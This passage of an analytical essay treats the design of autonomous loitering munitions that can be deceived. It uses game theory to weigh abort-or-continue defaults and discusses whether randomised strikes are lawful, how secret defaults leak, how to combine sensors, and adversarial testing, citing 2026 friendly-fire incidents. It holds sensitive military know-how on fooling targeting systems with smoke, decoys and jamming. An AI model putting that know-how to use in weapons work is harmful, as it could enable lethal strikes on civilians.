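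An official quoted in The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) said the shootdown came soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. In June, three men whom Iranian state television presented as air force pilots said they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait below 50 feet, in radio silence, and bombed Camp Buehring, an American base. They said the raid had confused the Kuwaitis so much that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15s.

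There are good reasons to be cautious about the pilots' claim. The men hid their faces and wore no insignia, and Iran gains from taking credit. Binnie (2026) reports in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* that they placed the raid on the second day of the war, while the F-15s fell on the third day by local time. Time zones may explain the gap, since it was still 1 March in Washington. Binnie also notes that the report of a single F/A-18 remains uncorroborated. Even by their own account, the pilots went to bomb a base, and the confusion was a by-product.

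No investigation findings on the three aircraft appear to be public as of early December. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), last updated on 5 October, lists them as lost to friendly fire, citing CENTCOM, and doesn't name who fired. By contrast, CENTCOM has already confirmed in a preliminary investigation that a US F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December went down because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

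The Kuwait case is therefore weak evidence that Iran caused the error, and no evidence about machine defaults. It does suggest that an enemy could cause mistakes without jamming or spoofing. Suppose an enemy jet is ten times as likely as a friendly one to look hostile to a pilot or a computer. If one unknown jet in 1,000 is an enemy, a jet that looks hostile has about a 1% chance of being one. If a few real intruders raise the expected share to one in 20, that chance rises to about 34%. This is just above the one-third threshold from the earlier warship example, so an enemy could get friendly aircraft shot down just by sending in a few of its own.

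### Abort or continue as a game

The threshold rule treats doubt as a matter of chance. When an enemy can cause it, the better model is a game in which each side chooses while trying to anticipate the other. Here are invented payoffs to the weapon's user:

| | The doubt is natural | The enemy caused the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon aborts | 0 | −4 |
| The weapon continues | −10 | +2 |

If the doubt arose naturally here, the target is probably the wrong one, so aborting loses nothing and continuing leads to a mistaken attack. But if the enemy caused the doubt to protect a real launcher, aborting lets the launcher escape when continuing would have destroyed it.

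Suppose the enemy gains whatever the user loses. If the weapon always aborts, the enemy causes doubt every time and the user gets −4. If the weapon always continues, the enemy stops causing doubt, any remaining doubt is natural, and the user gets −10. The user can do better than either fixed default.

Now let the weapon abort with probability a. When the doubt is natural, the average payoff is −10(1 − a). When the enemy caused it, the average is −4a + 2(1 − a), or 2 − 6a. The enemy will pick whichever is worse for the user, so the user should make the two equal:

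−10 + 10a = 2 − 6a

This gives a = 12/16, or three aborts in four, and a payoff of −2.5 whatever the enemy does. The enemy's best reply is to cause five doubts in every eight. If it caused more, the user would do better by always continuing, and if it caused fewer, by always aborting.

An enemy has less power in practice than in the game, because it can't control how often dust or glare causes doubt. If the user knows from experience that the enemy causes only one doubt in five, always aborting gives −0.8 on average, while randomising still gives −2.5. Randomising protects the user against an enemy who adapts, but its average result is worse than that of always aborting if the enemy doesn't.

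An easier way to improve the result is to reduce the loss from an induced abort. If the force can usually find an escaped launcher again, that loss might fall from 4 to 1. Always aborting then loses at most 1, compared with about 0.8 for the best random mixture, so randomising gains little. This is another argument for weapons that can wait or come back.

A detector that recognises tampering could help too. If it flags 80% of induced doubts and 10% of natural ones, and the weapon continues only when a doubt is flagged, the average payoff is −1 for natural doubt and +0.8 for induced doubt, both better than −2.5. But the +2 in the table assumes that the enemy causes doubt only around real launchers. Jamming is evidence that an enemy is active, but it is little evidence of what the truck is. An enemy that learns the rule can set off the detector beside a milk tanker so that the weapon continues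 and kills the driver.

### Whether a weapon can act at random and still be predictable

The ICRC has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A munition that chose at random in mid-dive whether to continue would be statistically predictable. Its commander would know that about 25 of every 100 doubtful dives would continue, but neither the commander nor a platoon close to one of the trucks would know which ones.

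The force could avoid most of that problem by making the random choice before launch. It could set 30 of 40 munitions to abort by default and 10 to continue, and show each operator which setting applies. The enemy would face the same odds as before, but each operator could predict how their own munition would behave.

The harder problem with randomising is legal. In the ICRC's view, the person who activates the weapon must be satisfied that every strike it could make would be lawful, and a random draw gives no information about the truck. If the doubt is serious enough that the law requires the attacker to hold back, strikes by the ten munitions set to continue would be unlawful whatever the mixture. Randomising is therefore acceptable only among options that are each lawful on their own. The draw could set how long a munition circles, which side it looks from next, or whether it returns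 in five minutes or twenty, without deciding whether it strikes. The enemy would then have to keep up its smoke without knowing for how long.

### Keeping the default secret

Armed forces normally keep their rules of engagement secret, and they could keep a weapon's default secret too. The secret may not last long, because the enemy can watch what the weapon does. Suppose munitions set to abort break off 90% of the time when they meet smoke, and those set to continue break off 20% of the time. If an enemy initially thinks the two settings are equally likely and then sees three munitions in a row break off, the odds are about 91 to 1 that the default is to abort. Recovered wreckage could reveal the default sooner.

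Operators, nearby friendly units, allies who share the airspace, and the lawyers who review the weapon all need to know its default response. With so many people informed, it is likely to leak. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. For weapons, this means keeping exact thresholds and waiting times secret and changing them often, while choosing a default that the force could accept even if the enemy knew it.

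### Independent sensors

A second sensor can make it harder or easier for an enemy to force an abort, depending on how the designers combine the two. Suppose the enemy's smoke has a 60% chance of making the camera's readings uncertain and, independently, a 20% chance of doing the same to a small radar. If uncertainty in either sensor triggers an abort, the enemy succeeds 68% of the time, compared with 60% against the camera alone. If both must be uncertain, the enemy succeeds only 12% of the time.

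The second rule also has a weakness, because a decoy then needs to fool only one sensor to keep the attack going. When the sensors' readings conflict, holding seems better than either rule, provided the weapon has time. The assumption that the sensors are independent also needs checking. Some military smokes block infrared as well as visible light, and a good decoy may include a heater and a radar reflector. Two satellite receivers are hardly independent if one jammer can reach both. It is better to pair a satellite receiver with a camera that matches the ground to a stored map, because the enemy needs a different method to fool the camera.

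### Doubt in many weapons at once

A single munition can't easily distinguish natural doubt from the effects of an attack, but a group can compare when its members begin to doubt. Suppose each of 40 munitions has a 2% chance of natural doubt in any given minute. If the doubts are independent, ten or more will arise in the same minute about once in 200 million minutes. Ten at once therefore almost certainly have a common cause.

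The cause may still be a dust storm or the setting sun. The software can narrow down the cause by checking whether the affected munitions are all on one side of a hill, as they might be with a jammer, or all facing west at dusk. Smoke that appears over every likely target and nowhere else would be more suspicious than smoke spread across the whole valley.

How the group responds matters more than how it detects the pattern. The system should not lower its engagement threshold when it suspects an attack, because an enemy could then trigger the alarm to make the weapons less careful. Crews who expect an attack already tend to engage too readily, as happened on the Vincennes. It is safer to gather more information by having some munitions climb and others look from another side, and to give the operator one summary instead of ten questions. The force should also hold some munitions back, because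 the enemy can probably do to the next group whatever it did to the first.

### Testing against people who try to win

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires tests to show that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A fixed set of test images can't show this, because the test doesn't include an opponent trying to defeat the software.

In a 2023 book, Scharre describes a test that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran with a squad of US Marines. For six days, engineers trained a system to detect people by having the Marines walk around in front of it. They then asked the eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted across the open ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. The Marines didn't need to know anything about neural networks to do this. Because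 the system missed them entirely, a default triggered by low confidence wouldn't have started.

Testers of a loitering munition could give a team a truck, a week and a small budget, tell the team what the munition does by default when it loses confidence, and ask them to cause as many wrong aborts and wrong strikes as they can. The cheapest method the team finds for each default would be more useful than its success rate, which wouldn't predict the rate in war because a real enemy may be more or less inventive. If a $100 canister reliably defeats the munition, the force should fix that before it debates whether the confidence threshold should be 0.8 or 0.9. Testers will also need to repeat the test during a war, probably every few weeks if Excalibur's record in Ukraine is typical.
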